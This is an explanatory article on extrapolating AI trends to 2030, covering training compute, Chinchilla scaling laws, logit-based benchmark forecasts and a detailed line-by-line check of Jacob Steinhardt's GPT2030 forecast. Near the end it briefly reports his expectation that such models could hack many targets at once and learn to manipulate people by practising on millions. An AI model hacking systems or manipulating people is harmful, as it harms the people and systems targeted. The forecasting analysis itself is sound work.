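# Forecasting the large AI models of 2030 by extrapolating current trends

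## Training compute, scaling laws and carrying a trend forward

Several researchers have tried to forecast how much computation will go into training the largest AI models of 2030, what that will cost, how big the models will be and what work they will do. Most of these researchers measure how fast some quantity has grown and carry that growth forward. Jacob Steinhardt, a statistician and machine-learning researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, has taught this method to students and used it on AI. Many of the measurements come from databases of more than 3,200 machine-learning systems kept by Epoch AI, a nonprofit research institute. Epoch AI's 2025 report *AI in 2030*, commissioned by Google DeepMind, applies the method to chips, money, data and electricity as well as to what models can do.

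### What one can count about a large model

These systems are mostly large language models, programs that produce text (and increasingly images, or actions on a computer) one token at a time. A token is roughly three quarters of an English word. A model's size is its number of parameters, the adjustable numbers inside it, of which there are billions.

Developers make such a model in two stages. In pretraining, they run an enormous amount of data through it. At every token, the model computes a probability for each possible next token, and the training software slightly adjusts all the parameters so that the actual next token would have had a higher probability. The loss measures the model's average prediction error, so lower is better. Post-training then makes the model useful. Developers train it on examples of good answers. They also use reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts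 problems many times and the training strengthens whatever led to answers that pass a check. Post-training can use a lot of computation and little human data. Epoch AI estimates that for R1, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, tens of millions of tokens of human-made problems were used to generate trillions of tokens of training text. Inference is running the finished model to produce output.

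A FLOP is one floating-point operation, a single addition or multiplication, and a model's training compute is the total number of FLOP used to train it. A rule of thumb for pretraining is C ≈ 6ND, where C is compute, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens. The 6 comes from about two operations per parameter per token to make a prediction and about four more to work out the corrections to the parameters. Chinchilla, which DeepMind built in 2022, has 70 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, so its training compute was about 5.9 × 10²³ FLOP. Inference needs only the two operations for prediction, so Chinchilla uses about 1.4 × 10¹¹ FLOP for each token it generates.

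### The scaling law and the square-root rule

Loss falls with size and data so regularly that researchers can write it as a formula, a scaling law. The usual form is

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

where A, B, α and β are constants that researchers fit to many training runs. E is the error that no amount of size or data removes, since nobody can predict text perfectly. The other two terms shrink as the model and its data grow, but they shrink slowly. With an exponent of one third, halving the size term takes eight times as many parameters.

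With a fixed amount of compute, a developer who trains a larger model must train it on fewer tokens. The best split is the one at which 1 per cent more parameters would reduce the loss as much as 1 per cent more tokens. If the two exponents are equal, the best ratio of tokens to parameters is the same for any amount of compute. To find this ratio, Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind trained over 400 models of up to 16 billion parameters. They concluded in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022) that a developer who doubles a model's size should also double its training data. This led to a rule of thumb of 20 tokens per parameter. Substituting D = 20N into the compute formula gives C ≈ 120N², so the efficient model size and amount of data both grow as the square root of compute. With 100 times the compute, for example, a developer should train a model ten times as large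 on ten times as much data.

According to the survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), the earlier models GPT-3 and Gopher were trained on only one or two tokens per parameter. Chinchilla, trained to test the new recipe, used the same compute as Gopher with a quarter of the parameters and four times the data, and it beat Gopher across a wide range of tasks.

Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling*, noticed that the parameter counts in the original work were ambiguous, by as much as 15.2% for some models. They refitted the law under three readings of the counts, and the ratio of training tokens to parameters stayed near 20 each time. They then distorted the counts on purpose. Multiplying every count by the same factor changed the ratio but kept it the same at every level of compute. Adding a constant to every count,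 or understating the counts of large models while overstating those of small ones, made the ratio drift as compute rose. Errors that cause drift are the larger concern for 2030 projections, which apply the rule at around a million times Chinchilla's compute, where even a slight drift adds up.

Developers also depart from the recipe deliberately. It gives the lowest loss for a given training budget, but a company with many users also pays for inference. Many therefore train a smaller model on far more than 20 tokens per parameter, which costs more in training but saves money on every answer. The square-root rule overstates the size of such a model.

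When model size and data grow together, forecasters can combine them into one variable and write loss as a function of compute alone. *Meta Models* (2026) tests this live on a large training run by the Marin project. Marin's own law, L = 1.5 + A/C^α, came from a series of smaller runs and had a mean absolute error of 0.058 over 14 later measurements. A statistical model that also used the first five measurements of the large run reduced the error to 0.022. Both errors are small relative to the run's last scored loss of 2.25, but the run crashed less than 15% of the way through, so the test covers only its early part.

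### Algorithmic efficiency and effective compute

Better methods can produce a more capable model with the same training compute. Algorithmic efficiency describes how little compute it takes to reach a given performance. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI benchmarks*, put many tests on a common scale and estimated that the compute needed for the same capability falls by a factor of about six each year. Effective compute is training compute multiplied by the gain in algorithmic efficiency. If training compute grows fivefold in a year and methods become six times as efficient, effective compute grows thirtyfold.

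That thirtyfold is much softer than the fivefold inside it. The efficiency figure depends on how one measures capability, and it describes how cheaply a later developer can match an earlier model, which need not equal how far the same methods push the best models. Nor are the two factors independent. Epoch AI points to some evidence that researchers need growing compute to find better algorithms in the first place, in which case a slowdown in compute would drag efficiency down with it. There is also the matter of what effective compute buys. Redwood Research's *What does 10x-ing effective compute get you?* offers one conversion, which its author presents as speculation: each tenfold rise gives three times as many copies of the model, running 1.25 times as fast, and a twentyfold improvement in rank among human professionals. (Going from the 1,000th best software engineer to the 100th best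 would be a tenfold improvement.)

### Zeroth-order and first-order forecasts

Steinhardt's lecture notes, *Forecasting Zeroth and First Order*, describe two kinds of forecast, named with terms from mathematics. A zeroth-order approximation assumes that things will stay the same, while a first-order approximation extends the current trend. A student who guesses that the next homework will take seven hours, when the last three took between 12 and 16, would do better to assume that it will take about as long as those did. This zeroth-order approach is hard to beat for steady quantities, such as US deportations, which numbered 332,227 in 2016 and 337,287 in 2018, but it fails badly when something is growing. In mid-February 2020, most people implicitly expected the end of March to look much the same, but extending a line through the logarithm of COVID-19 case numbers by a few weeks gave quite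 good forecasts.

Zeroth-order forecasts of AI usually start from today's best system and add improvements that feel reasonable. Because these guesses aren't based on a measured rate of progress, they tend to be too low in a fast-moving field. A first-order forecast extends the measured past rate of progress, then adjusts for any reasons to expect that rate to change.

A forecaster first chooses a quantity to extrapolate, and the choice matters a great deal. For example, extrapolating the number of free intensive-care beds in February 2020 would have given no warning of the Covid-19 shortages that followed. Training compute is a good candidate because it has a natural unit and a long record, and because cost, power and model size are all tied to it.

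A quantity that multiplies by the same factor every year curves steeply upward on an ordinary graph but makes a straight line on a logarithmic axis, where each equal step up is a tenfold rise. The slope of the line gives the growth rate. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* dashboard, with figures as of November 2026, puts growth in the training compute of leading language models at fivefold a year since 2020, or a doubling every 5.2 months.

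Fitting a trend requires judgement, because forecasters have to choose which period and models to include. Steinhardt's notes put the growth of the largest AI experiments at around tenfold a year since 2012. *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (2025) cites an earlier estimate that large pretraining runs double in compute about every nine months, which is about 2.5-fold growth a year. Forecasters also have to choose the shape of the curve. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* fits seven shapes to the same data, including a straight line, lines with a break in them, a power law and an exponential. Curves that are hard to tell apart over the past few years can give very different forecasts for 2030.

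Training compute has grown because developers have used more chips at once, trained for longer and bought better chips. On Epoch AI's dashboard, training costs rise 3.5-fold a year and the performance that a dollar buys rises 1.49-fold. Multiplied together, these give 5.2-fold growth a year, close to the fivefold growth in compute, though the match is rough because the two series cover different periods. Most of the growth therefore comes from spending, so extending the trend mainly assumes that spending will keep rising at a similar rate.

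The forecaster then extends the line and looks for reasons why it might bend. Simple arithmetic reveals some limits. Tesla's revenue grew about 50% a year from 2015 to 2020, and Steinhardt notes that at this pace it would pass half the US economy by 2035. Even so, he thinks that most people underestimate how long trends last. Epoch AI similarly assumes that recent growth will continue unless there is an obvious reason it cannot. It adds that extending the 2020 trend would have predicted the largest training run of 2024 with reasonable accuracy.

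The chance that the trend bends can be estimated crudely from how long it has already lasted. *The Sigmoids Won't Save You*, a 2026 Astral Codex Ten essay, treats AI progress as a complete mystery and expects the trend, which has lasted seven years, to last another seven. This gives a 22% chance that it ends within two years, and the same formula gives about 36% for the four years to the end of 2030. The essay's larger point is that anyone confident that the trend will bend at a particular place needs a model of why it would bend there. That seems to me the right standard, and it applies equally to anyone confident that the trend won't bend.

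The last step is to give a range instead of a single number.

### Scores that stop at 100%

A test score cannot go past 100% even if compute keeps multiplying, so forecasters convert scores before fitting a line to them. The usual conversion is the logit, which *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* (2026) writes as log(s/(100 − s)) for a score of s per cent. The fraction is the ratio of what a model gets right to what it gets wrong. Going from 2% to 4% roughly doubles this ratio and raises the logit by 0.71. Going from 10% to 20% slightly more than doubles it and raises the logit by 0.81, a similar amount, although the gain in percentage points is five times as large. The scale is symmetric, so going from 96% to 98%, which halves the errors, also raises the logit by 0.71.

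A straight line on the logit scale is an S-shaped curve, or sigmoid, on an ordinary scale. Benchmark scores are likely to follow this shape because they stay near zero while a test is far too hard, climb as models improve, and flatten once the test is too easy. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* uses the sigmoid as its basic equation, with each score depending on the gap between a model's capability and the test's difficulty. Multiple-choice tests need a correction because guessing among four options earns 25% on average. For its own projections, Epoch AI rescales each score to run from random chance to a perfect score, keeps only the models that were plausibly the best at the time, and fits a sigmoid against time with a 90% band around it. Epoch AI warns that the true uncertainty is wider than the band.

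*How predictable is language model benchmark performance?* (2023) tested this kind of extrapolation on past data. The researchers used a scaling law to estimate each model's loss from its size and training data, then fitted a sigmoid curve relating loss to benchmark scores. They left out the largest models to see how well the curve predicted their scores. Across a tenfold increase in compute, predictions on broad benchmarks were off by an average of 6 percentage points. The error grew with larger increases, and predictions for some individual tasks were far off. The method also doesn't work for a benchmark on which every model still scores near zero, because there is no trend to extend. If training compute grows fivefold a year, a tenfold increase takes less than a year and a half, so these results are decent evidence for short forecasts and much weaker evidence for forecasts of 2030.

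In *Forecasting ML Benchmarks in 2023*, Steinhardt forecast the best score on MATH, a set of hard high-school mathematics problems. The best score had risen from 6.9% in March 2021 to 50.3% in June 2022, about 2.9 points a month. At that pace it would reach 85.1% a year later and pass 100% about five months after that. Progress on other tests had usually slowed after a first leap, so he guessed at 60% of the old pace, which gives 71%. He also added up specific improvements that looked easy to make, allowed a 12% chance that nobody would make significant progress, and moved a little towards the consensus on Metaculus, a forecasting site. His final forecast had a median of 73%, with a 10th percentile of 55% and a 90th percentile of 90%. A straight line on a logit scale through the same two scores gives about 88%. The logit scale keeps the forecast below 100%, but the caution in Steinhardt's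 forecast came from his judgement about how progress slows, not from a choice of scale.

Compute has natural units, but *AI benchmarking has a Y-axis problem* argues that most benchmark scores do not, so a slope or an apparent speed-up may reflect only how the test awards points. The logit transform deals with the limits at the ends of the scale but does not solve this problem.

### From Grok 4 to 2030

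Grok 4, which xAI released in mid-2025, took about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP to train, the largest total that Epoch AI knows of. The biggest AI cluster of 2020, which could do about 10¹⁸ FLOP a second at its peak, would have needed about 16 years to do that much computation. If training compute keeps growing fivefold a year, it will multiply by 5^4.5, or about 1,400, in the 4.5 years from mid-2025 to the beginning of 2030. The largest training run would then use about 7 × 10²⁹ FLOP.

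The fivefold rate is an estimate, with a 90% confidence interval from fourfold to sixfold. The table applies all three rates to Grok 4's training compute, and to starting points a fifth as large and twice as large.

| Compute in mid-2025 (FLOP) | 4× a year | 5× a year | 6× a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 × 10²⁶ | 5.1 × 10²⁸ | 1.4 × 10²⁹ | 3.2 × 10²⁹ |
| 5 × 10²⁶ (Grok 4) | 2.6 × 10²⁹ | 7.0 × 10²⁹ | 1.6 × 10³⁰ |
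| 1 × 10²⁷ | 5.1 × 10²⁹ | 1.4 × 10³⁰ | 3.2 × 10³⁰ |

In the Grok 4 row, uncertainty in the growth rate alone changes the answer by a factor of six. An error in the starting point does not compound, so a start five times too high gives a result five times too high, the same as being one year out on the date. Over long periods, an error in the rate matters more. With the nine-month doubling time, Grok 4's total doubles six times in 4.5 years, growing only 64-fold to 3.2 × 10²⁸, well below every other value in its row.

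A forecaster in 2025 could plausibly have used the other starting points in the table. OpenAI's GPT-5 came out within weeks of Grok 4, and earlier GPT releases had each been about a hundred times larger than the one before. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* calculates that GPT-5 would have needed 10²⁷ FLOP of pretraining to continue that pattern, but Epoch AI estimates that it used less than its predecessor. A forecaster who took GPT-5 as the frontier would have started lower than one who took Grok 4, and one who assumed that OpenAI had continued its hundredfold increases would have started higher. The starting point also depends on whether the figure covers pretraining alone or post-training too, and sources differ on this.

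Finding a current starting point has since become harder. *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* (Costa, 2026) checked 27 closed systems, whose makers keep the model itself private, and found no training-compute figure for 19 of them, including every closed release from 2026 in the sample. A forecaster in December 2026 therefore still has to start from Grok 4 and extrapolate to the present, where the trend implies that the largest training run uses about 5 × 10²⁷ FLOP.

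An outdated starting figure can make a forecast too low after only one year, as happened with AI companies' revenue. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reviews a survey that asked for the combined annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI at the end of 2025. The survey gave $4.7 billion as the current figure, but the OpenAI part was months old, and the real total at the end of 2024 was about $6.4 billion. Many respondents expected revenue to grow two- to threefold a year. Tripling the old figure gives $14.1 billion, and tripling the correct one gives $19.2 billion. Revenue actually grew 4.8-fold, to $30.4 billion. A forecast that tripled the survey's figure was therefore too low by a factor of about 1.4 because of the old number and by a further factor of 1.6 because of the low growth rate.

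## Steinhardt's 2023 forecast of GPT2030

In June 2023, a few months after OpenAI released GPT-4, Steinhardt used first-order forecasting to describe a whole future model instead of a single test score. He already had reason to distrust guesses based on what seems reasonable. In *AI Forecasting*, a review he published that August, he reports that he had commissioned forecasters to predict benchmark scores, and the true scores fell at the far upper end of what they had thought possible. He and the experts he talked to had also expected too little.

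He named the hypothetical system GPT2030 and gave it the abilities, computing resources and running speed that he would project for large language models in 2030. He made five predictions about it, with ranges in brackets for two of them:

- It will be superhuman at specific tasks, including coding, hacking and mathematics.
- It will work about 5 times as fast as a human [0.5 to 20 times].
- The organization that trains it will have enough compute to run copies that do 1.8 million human-years of work [0.4 to 10 million].
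- Its copies will be able to learn in parallel, at a rate of about 2,500 human-years of learning a day.
- Developers will train it on new kinds of data beyond text and images, perhaps molecular structures, network traffic or brain scans.

Steinhardt calls these properties his median bet. The brackets run from the 25th to the 75th percentile of his estimate, so even if he is perfectly calibrated, the truth should fall outside them half the time. He says they are probably too narrow, because he forecast only the main line of development and did not account for other kinds of surprises. He is more confident that GPT2030 will not be "GPT-4 but a bit better". By his rough count, the compute used to train GPT-3 could do 3,400 human-years of work, and the compute used to train GPT-4 could do 130,000. His figure for 2030 is about 14 times the GPT-4 figure.

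### The skills he expected

The first prediction is the least mathematical of the five. Steinhardt looked at how fast scores were rising and at what other forecasters expected, and then used his judgement.

GPT-4 had beaten a strong human baseline on interview-style coding problems written after its training data ended, and DeepMind's AlphaCode had matched the median competitor in CodeForces programming contests. On APPS, a harder set of problems, AlphaCode scored 7.8% and a newer system, Parsel, scored 25.5%. Metaculus forecasters gave 2027 as the median year for a score of 80% on APPS, a level Steinhardt thought would beat all but the very best human programmers. He expected hacking to improve along with coding, and pointed out that a model can keep searching a large codebase for weaknesses for longer than a person can.

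Steinhardt expected GPT2030 to be better than most professional mathematicians at proving well-posed theorems. He proposed a test in which GPT2030 and the mathematics faculty at the University of California, San Diego would try to prove five random theorem statements from the *Electronic Journal of Combinatorics*. He gave GPT2030 a 50% chance of proving more of them than the median faculty member, and doing so faster than the median time.

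Steinhardt expected superhuman skills because models learn from internet data, whereas evolution shaped human abilities. People are very good at recognising what happens in a video and comparatively poor at mathematics, so a model that matched them on video would probably be well past them on mathematics, programming and hacking. He saw no strong reason for abilities to level off at or just below human level. The same reasoning made him cautious about robots, since people are well adapted to physical work and data on it is expensive to collect. He gave only a 40% chance that a general-purpose model in 2030 could assemble a scale replica of a Ferrari on its own.

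Steinhardt expected developers to train models on new kinds of data for two reasons. First, they were starting to run out of text, and some of the largest other collections are scientific. He expected astronomy to produce exabytes (billions of gigabytes) of data a day before long, and genomics already produced about a tenth of an exabyte a day. Second, developers could make money from models that discuss proteins or engineering drawings with the people who work on them. A model trained on such data might have better intuitions about stars and genes than any human but still struggle with basic physical tasks.

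A critic who posts on Twitter as xuan accepted that models would get faster, run in many copies and train on more kinds of data, but not that they would have the predicted superhuman skills. She cited studies in which transformers, the type of neural network behind these models, learned shortcuts to multi-step reasoning problems instead of the general method, and she doubted that more data or compute would fix this. A reply pointed out that seven years gives researchers a long time to find a better type of network. The forecast's claims about speed and copies follow from arithmetic on compute and could be right even if the models' skills fell short of the forecast.

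### Training overhang, line by line

Steinhardt gets the figure of 1.8 million years by comparing the computation needed to train a model with the computation needed to run it. An organization that has just trained a model still owns or rents the machines it used, and can run copies of the model on them. Steinhardt calls the ratio of training computation to running computation the training overhang, and expresses it as the amount of human work the copies could do.

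Steinhardt converts tokens into human time using an estimate that people think at 380 words, or about 500 tokens, a minute.

| Step | Arithmetic | Result |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3's training compute, in forward passes | 3.1 × 10²³ ÷ 3.5 × 10¹¹ | 9 × 10¹¹ passes |
| Tokens in one human-year | 500 a minute × 525,600 minutes | 2.6 × 10⁸ |
| GPT-3's overhang | 9 × 10¹¹ ÷ 2.6 × 10⁸ | about 3,400 human-years |
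| Training compute in 2030 | √(4.7 × 10²⁸ × 2.3 × 10²⁷) | about 10²⁸ FLOP |
| Growth in compute since GPT-3 | 10²⁸ ÷ 3.1 × 10²³ | about 33,000-fold |
| Growth in overhang | √33,000 | about 180-fold |
| Overhang in 2030 | 3,400 × 180 | about 620,000 human-years |
| Correction for GPT-3's inefficient recipe | 620,000 × 4 | 2.5 million human-years |

Steinhardt's compute figure for 2030 is the geometric mean of two forecasts, which is their midpoint on a logarithmic scale. Tamay Besiroglu and colleagues had analysed more than 500 models and projected 4.7 × 10²⁸ FLOP, with a range from 5.1 × 10²⁶ to 3.0 × 10³⁰. Metaculus forecasters expected only 2.3 × 10²⁷ by the start of 2031. Steinhardt's figure is 33,000 times the compute used for GPT-3, which implies growth of about 2.8-fold a year over ten years, compared with the fivefold growth that Epoch AI now measures. If fivefold growth continues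 from Grok 4 to 2030, the largest training run will use about 70 times as much compute as he assumed, and the same derivation would give roughly eight times as many human-years.

Training takes about three times as much computation per token as inference, so the compute used to train a model on D tokens could generate about 3D tokens, whatever the model's size. Overhang therefore depends only on the amount of training data, which grows as the square root of training compute under the Chinchilla recipe.

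Steinhardt includes the factor of four because OpenAI trained GPT-3 on too few tokens for its size. He estimates that the ideal model for GPT-3's compute would have been a quarter as large. The rule of 20 tokens per parameter gives about 51 billion parameters, and GPT-3's actual 175 billion is 3.4 times as many. With 10²⁸ FLOP, a developer following that rule would train a model of about 9 trillion parameters on about 180 trillion tokens, and its overhang would be about 2.1 million human-years. This is close to 2.5 million, so starting from GPT-3 introduces little error.

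### Correcting for scarce data

The table assumes that a developer in 2030 can find all the data the recipe requires. Steinhardt doubted this and calculated two bounds.

For the lower bound, Steinhardt used a projection that developers would run out of high-quality text by 2026. If nothing could replace that text, data would grow only 8-fold by 2030, and overhang would grow 8-fold instead of 180-fold. He thought this too pessimistic, since developers would almost certainly find some use for poorer or machine-made text. His own numbers support this view, since an 8-fold rise, with the correction for GPT-3's recipe, gives about 109,000 human-years, which is less than his guess for GPT-4, which already existed.

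For his upper bound, Steinhardt supposed that models would write their own training data. In one method, a model writes 32 attempts at each problem and trains on only some of them, say 5. Each training example then takes 6.4 attempts to generate, each equivalent to one forward pass, and updating the parameters takes the equivalent of two more. The total is 8.4 forward passes, against 3 for ordinary text, so training takes 2.8 times as much compute per token. By the square-root rule, this raises the growth in overhang from 180-fold to about 300-fold.

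Between these bounds, Steinhardt settled on a rise of 12-fold to 200-fold, with a central estimate of 100-fold, and wrote that this yields around 1.8 million human-years. But GPT-3's 3,400 years, times 4 for the inefficient recipe, times 100, is about 1.4 million. Reaching 1.8 million would take a factor of about 130. Similarly, the 12-fold rise at the bottom of his range gives about 160,000 years, while his stated 25th percentile is 400,000. He describes the final range as subjective, and the gap between 1.4 and 1.8 million is small next to a range that spans a factor of 25. Still, the central figure is better read as a judgement that the total is somewhere above a million years than as the output of the formula.

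Holden Karnofsky, following a 2020 report by Ajeya Cotra, had estimated that the compute used to train a human-level model would be enough to run 100 million copies of it for a year each. He assumed a training run of 10³⁰ FLOP, 100 times Steinhardt's. At that scale, the square-root rule raises Steinhardt's estimate from 1.8 million copies to 18 million, and Steinhardt thought 100 million was a bit high.

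Steinhardt also decided against using a Metaculus forecast that the largest model at the start of 2030 would have 2.5 × 10¹⁵ parameters. He estimated that a model that large would take so much compute to run that the overhang would be about the same as GPT-3's. He argued that the largest model by parameter count is usually not the best one, citing BaGuaLu, which had 174 trillion parameters but was not state of the art. His own derivation implies a model of about 8 trillion parameters that uses 1.6 × 10¹³ FLOP per forward pass.

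### Five times human speed, or 125 times

To estimate GPT2030's speed relative to people, Steinhardt needed a human speed for comparison and a measurement of how fast current models run. People read about 300 words a minute, speak about 160 and can follow recorded speech at about 400. A 2016 study of inner speech estimated that people think at 380 words a minute, and he used that figure because most of the others are close to it.

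Lev McKinney measured the models' speed by asking them to count upwards and timing how long they took to produce between 100 and 1,900 tokens. He fitted a straight line to the times so that the delay before the first token would not distort the speed. In early April 2023 GPT-4 produced 493 tokens a minute, almost exactly the human rate, and GPT-3.5 produced 1,641. Within about two months GPT-4 was nearly 50% faster.

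Steinhardt chose 5 times human speed because faster text than that brings diminishing practical benefit, not by extrapolating these numbers. He says he spent more than ten hours looking at trends in model size and chips and mostly concluded that he was very uncertain. Among the open models McKinney tested, making a model k times larger cut its speed by a factor of about k^0.6. GPT2030 as derived above would need about 16 times as much computation per token as GPT-4, so size alone would make it about 5 times slower. To be 5 times faster than a human, it would need roughly a 26-fold gain from better chips and software. Steinhardt expected companies to pursue that gain because users want quick answers.

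He then argued that a developer could pay more to run the model much faster. The argument comes from *How fast can we perform a forward pass?*, which he published a year earlier. Running a model consists mostly of multiplying large matrices, one after another. A developer can cut each matrix into square blocks and give each block to a different chip. The blocks have side R, the smallest size that keeps a chip fully busy. With smaller blocks, the chip spends part of its time waiting for data. Each chip multiplies its block by a batch of R inputs at once, which takes about R³ operations.

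If the developer shrinks both the blocks and the batch by a factor of k, each chip has k³ times less work to do per step but runs at only 1/k of its full speed because of the waiting. Each step therefore finishes k² times sooner, and the chips together produce k times less text. With k = 5, a model that runs at 5 times human speed would run at 125 times human speed, and each token would cost 5 times as much. One fast copy would replace k³ = 125 ordinary ones.

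The rule fails once most of the time goes to sending signals across the network, a delay that smaller blocks do not shorten. Steinhardt put this delay at one to two microseconds per multiplication in 2022. Epoch AI's *Inference Economics of Language Models* repeats his rule that speed quadruples for each doubling of cost per token, and finds that the delay is a critical bottleneck in practice. The delay does not obviously rule out 125 times human speed, which allows 0.96 milliseconds per token. A model like Chinchilla needs 160 multiplications in a row, so a delay of 1.5 microseconds in each adds up to 0.24 milliseconds, a quarter of that time. The delay would take up much more of the time in a deeper model or on a cluster with a slower network. Steinhardt also noted that newer Nvidia chips had gained computing power faster than memory speed, which raises R and makes this kind of splitting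 less effective.

The forecast's most quoted numbers combine speed with overhang, and some of them need correcting. Steinhardt wrote that 1.8 million copies running at 5 times human speed could each do a year's work in 2.4 months. But overhang is a total amount of computation, so the machines that trained the model would need as long to get through it as training took, however fast each copy runs. Elsewhere in the forecast he allows up to 1.2 years for training, in which case the 1.8 million years of work would also take 1.2 years on those machines. The 2.4-month figure is right if the developer trained the model in 2.4 months or has since expanded its hardware about sixfold. Steinhardt thought an organization with strong reasons might be able to expand its hardware tenfold.

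Steinhardt also claimed that 360,000 copies running at 125 times human speed could each do a year's work in three days. Tom Davidson, who builds models of how quickly AI could advance, noticed that this would take more compute than the forecast allowed. Steinhardt thanked the reader who passed this on and said he had fixed it, though versions of the essay on some forums still have the old number. Running at 125 times human speed cuts the number of copies by a factor of 125, from 1.8 million to 14,400, which together would do 14,400 years of work in three days.

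### A million copies learning at once

Steinhardt credits the fourth prediction to Geoffrey Hinton. All copies of a model have identical parameters, so an update computed from one copy's experience can be applied to all the others. If a company deployed a model to a million users and updated the parameters based on their conversations, then every hour the model would learn from a million hours of conversation, which is 114 years, longer than a human lifetime.

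Steinhardt estimated in two ways how many copies of the model could learn at the same time. First, if training took at most 1.2 years and the compute could do 1.8 million years of work, the same machines could run 1.5 million copies at human speed. Second, ChatGPT had 13 million daily active users in January 2023, and at a few minutes of text each, they received about 50,000 days' worth of human-speed text every day. Twenty times as many users would receive a million days' worth. Both estimates give at least a million copies, which would together do a million days of learning, or about 2,700 years, each day. He rounded this down to 2,500 years. His equivalent guess for GPT-4 was 125 years a day.

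Processing a million days of text in one day is useful only if the model can learn from that much text at once. Steinhardt argues that it can, because developers already compute each training update from millions of examples, and research on the noise in these updates predicts little waste until the number of examples passes a critical size.

This supports the claim that a model could process 2,500 years of conversation a day without much loss from doing so in parallel, but it doesn't show how much the model would learn. One reader of the forecast objected that a person who studies for a long time looks for gaps in their knowledge, follows a topic for months and connects it with others. A model that learns from conversations gets whatever its users bring, and users mostly ask for things they expect it to do well, so it would get the least practice where it is weakest. The objection seems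 right to me as a criticism of measuring the model's learning in years of conversation, but it is still true that no human can pool experience in this way.

### Why a human-year of text is not a human-year of work

The same difficulty affects the estimate of 1.8 million years, because Steinhardt calculated it by counting tokens and treating them as work. He raised several of the problems himself. People write code much more slowly than 380 words a minute, the rate he used for human thinking. Models are also wordy, so each of their words may accomplish less than a person's.

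Some of these problems can be given rough sizes:

- The 380 words a minute are flashes of thought, not sentences. Spelled out in full, the same study puts human thinking at about 4,200 words a minute. If a model has to spell everything out to reason as well as a person, a human-year of thought costs 11 times as many tokens, and 1.8 million years shrink to about 160,000.
- Steinhardt suspected that a word takes 1.5 or even 2 tokens, not 1.33. Two tokens a word would reduce the total by a third.
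- A year in the calculation is 525,600 minutes with no sleep. A person who works 2,000 hours a year puts in less than a quarter of that, so 1.8 million of these years equal about 7.9 million working years.
- Five months later, in *GPT-2030 and Catastrophic Drives*, Steinhardt himself assumed that humans run at roughly 4 tokens a second, half the earlier rate, which would double the total.

These choices can change the estimate about tenfold in either direction, without accounting for the quality of the work. On quality, Steinhardt said people should think of GPT2030 as a "sped-up worker" with an odd set of skills, not as a sped-up human. It would fail at some things that people find easy and do well at some that people find hard. He argued that the calculation is still informative when the numbers are very large. A model running at 125 times human speed would take minutes to do work that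 takes a person a day, provided it can do that kind of work.

rosehadshar's *How much is 1.8 million years of work?* (2024) estimates that doing that much work in 2.4 months would take about 40 million people working ordinary hours. The world has about 30 million software engineers, and Germany's labour force is about 44 million. The 2,500 years of learning a day is about a third of the time that all the world's PhD students spend studying, and more than ten times the work of all AI researchers. If the developer has only the machines it trained the model on, and training took 1.2 years, the equivalent workforce falls to about 6.6 million people, which is still far more than any company employs.

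### Experiments and autonomy

Steinhardt named two other obstacles to using this workforce besides its unusual mix of skills. One is the time and compute that experiments require. Simulated workers may write quickly, but that doesn't shorten an experiment on cells or materials, and experiments on a computer use compute that could otherwise run more copies of the model.

The other obstacle is limited autonomy, which Steinhardt considered the main bottleneck on faster research. In 2023 a model could reason for a few thousand tokens before it got stuck and its output deteriorated. His very rough guess was that GPT2030 would run for "several human-equivalent days" before a person had to reset or redirect it. At 5 times human speed, it would need human attention every several hours. If "several" means three eight-hour days at 500 tokens a minute, that is 720,000 tokens, roughly a 200-fold improvement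 over seven years.

He gave no derivation for it, and Daniel Kokotajlo, another AI forecaster, asked where it came from. Kokotajlo expected that a model able to work reliably for a day on many kinds of task would quickly generalize to weeks, months and beyond. He also thought that such models would speed up AI research enough for GPT2030's abilities to arrive sooner. Another reader replied that human employees can also work for months without supervision, but managers check on them every few days because employees lose track of what the project needs. On this view, how long a model runs alone depends partly on how quickly people's wishes change, and better models would not remove that limit. The length of time a model can work alone is the least supported quantity in the forecast, and much of the forecast's practical meaning depends on it.

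### What he inferred for research and misuse

Steinhardt expected GPT2030 to have the greatest effect on tasks that suit its skills, need only data that is quick to collect, and can either be split into parts the model does reliably or have their results checked automatically.

Mathematics meets all of these conditions, since a mathematician needs no laboratory and a proof can be checked. Steinhardt predicted that GPT2030 could automate almost all mathematics research. By his count, the United States has only about 3,000 mathematicians, and he thought GPT2030 could produce ten or more times mathematicians' annual output every few days. On the cautious assumption of 1.5 million copies running at human speed, three days give about 12,000 years of thinking, four times what those 3,000 people could do in a year of working around the clock.

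In machine-learning research, Steinhardt expected GPT2030 to write the code, run the experiments and produce the plots and write-ups, while people would still choose the experiments and judge the results. A graduate student in 2030 might then have the resources that a professor with several strong students had in 2023. He also expected parts of social science to speed up, because the work behind many papers is largely finding, sorting and labelling sources, which can be split into simple steps.

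The same conditions make hacking a natural use for GPT2030. Searching one target for one type of weakness is a contained task, and the attacker finds out at once whether the attack works. A model could also practise on open-source code before attacking a real system. Steinhardt concluded that GPT2030 could attack many targets quickly and at the same time. Several readers replied that defenders would have the same model, and that someone who checks their own software thoroughly enough can leave nothing for attackers to find. Another reader answered that many defenders never install fixes, citing a survey of 127 home routers in which 46 had received no security update for a year. Steinhardt's argument shows that attacks would become cheaper, but whether attackers gain on defenders depends on how fast people patch their systems, which the forecast does not cover.

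Steinhardt's second worry was manipulation. A con artist improves by practising on hundreds of people, and a model could practise on millions. This argument has the same weakness as the learning estimate, because it assumes that the model learns as much about persuasion from an ordinary conversation as a con artist learns from a victim.

### What he said about it afterwards

In November 2023, Steinhardt described the forecast in *Forecasting AI (Overview)* as a "concrete (but very uncertain) picture" of the end of the decade. The same month, in *GPT-2030 and Catastrophic Drives*, he wrote that GPT2030's properties were still roughly his median estimate for 2030. GPT2030 could prove theorems and write software faster than any person but still be worse than a person at planning. The same paper introduced a stronger system, GPT2030++, which adds human-level planning, decision-making and understanding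 of how the world works. His median date for GPT2030++ was 2035.

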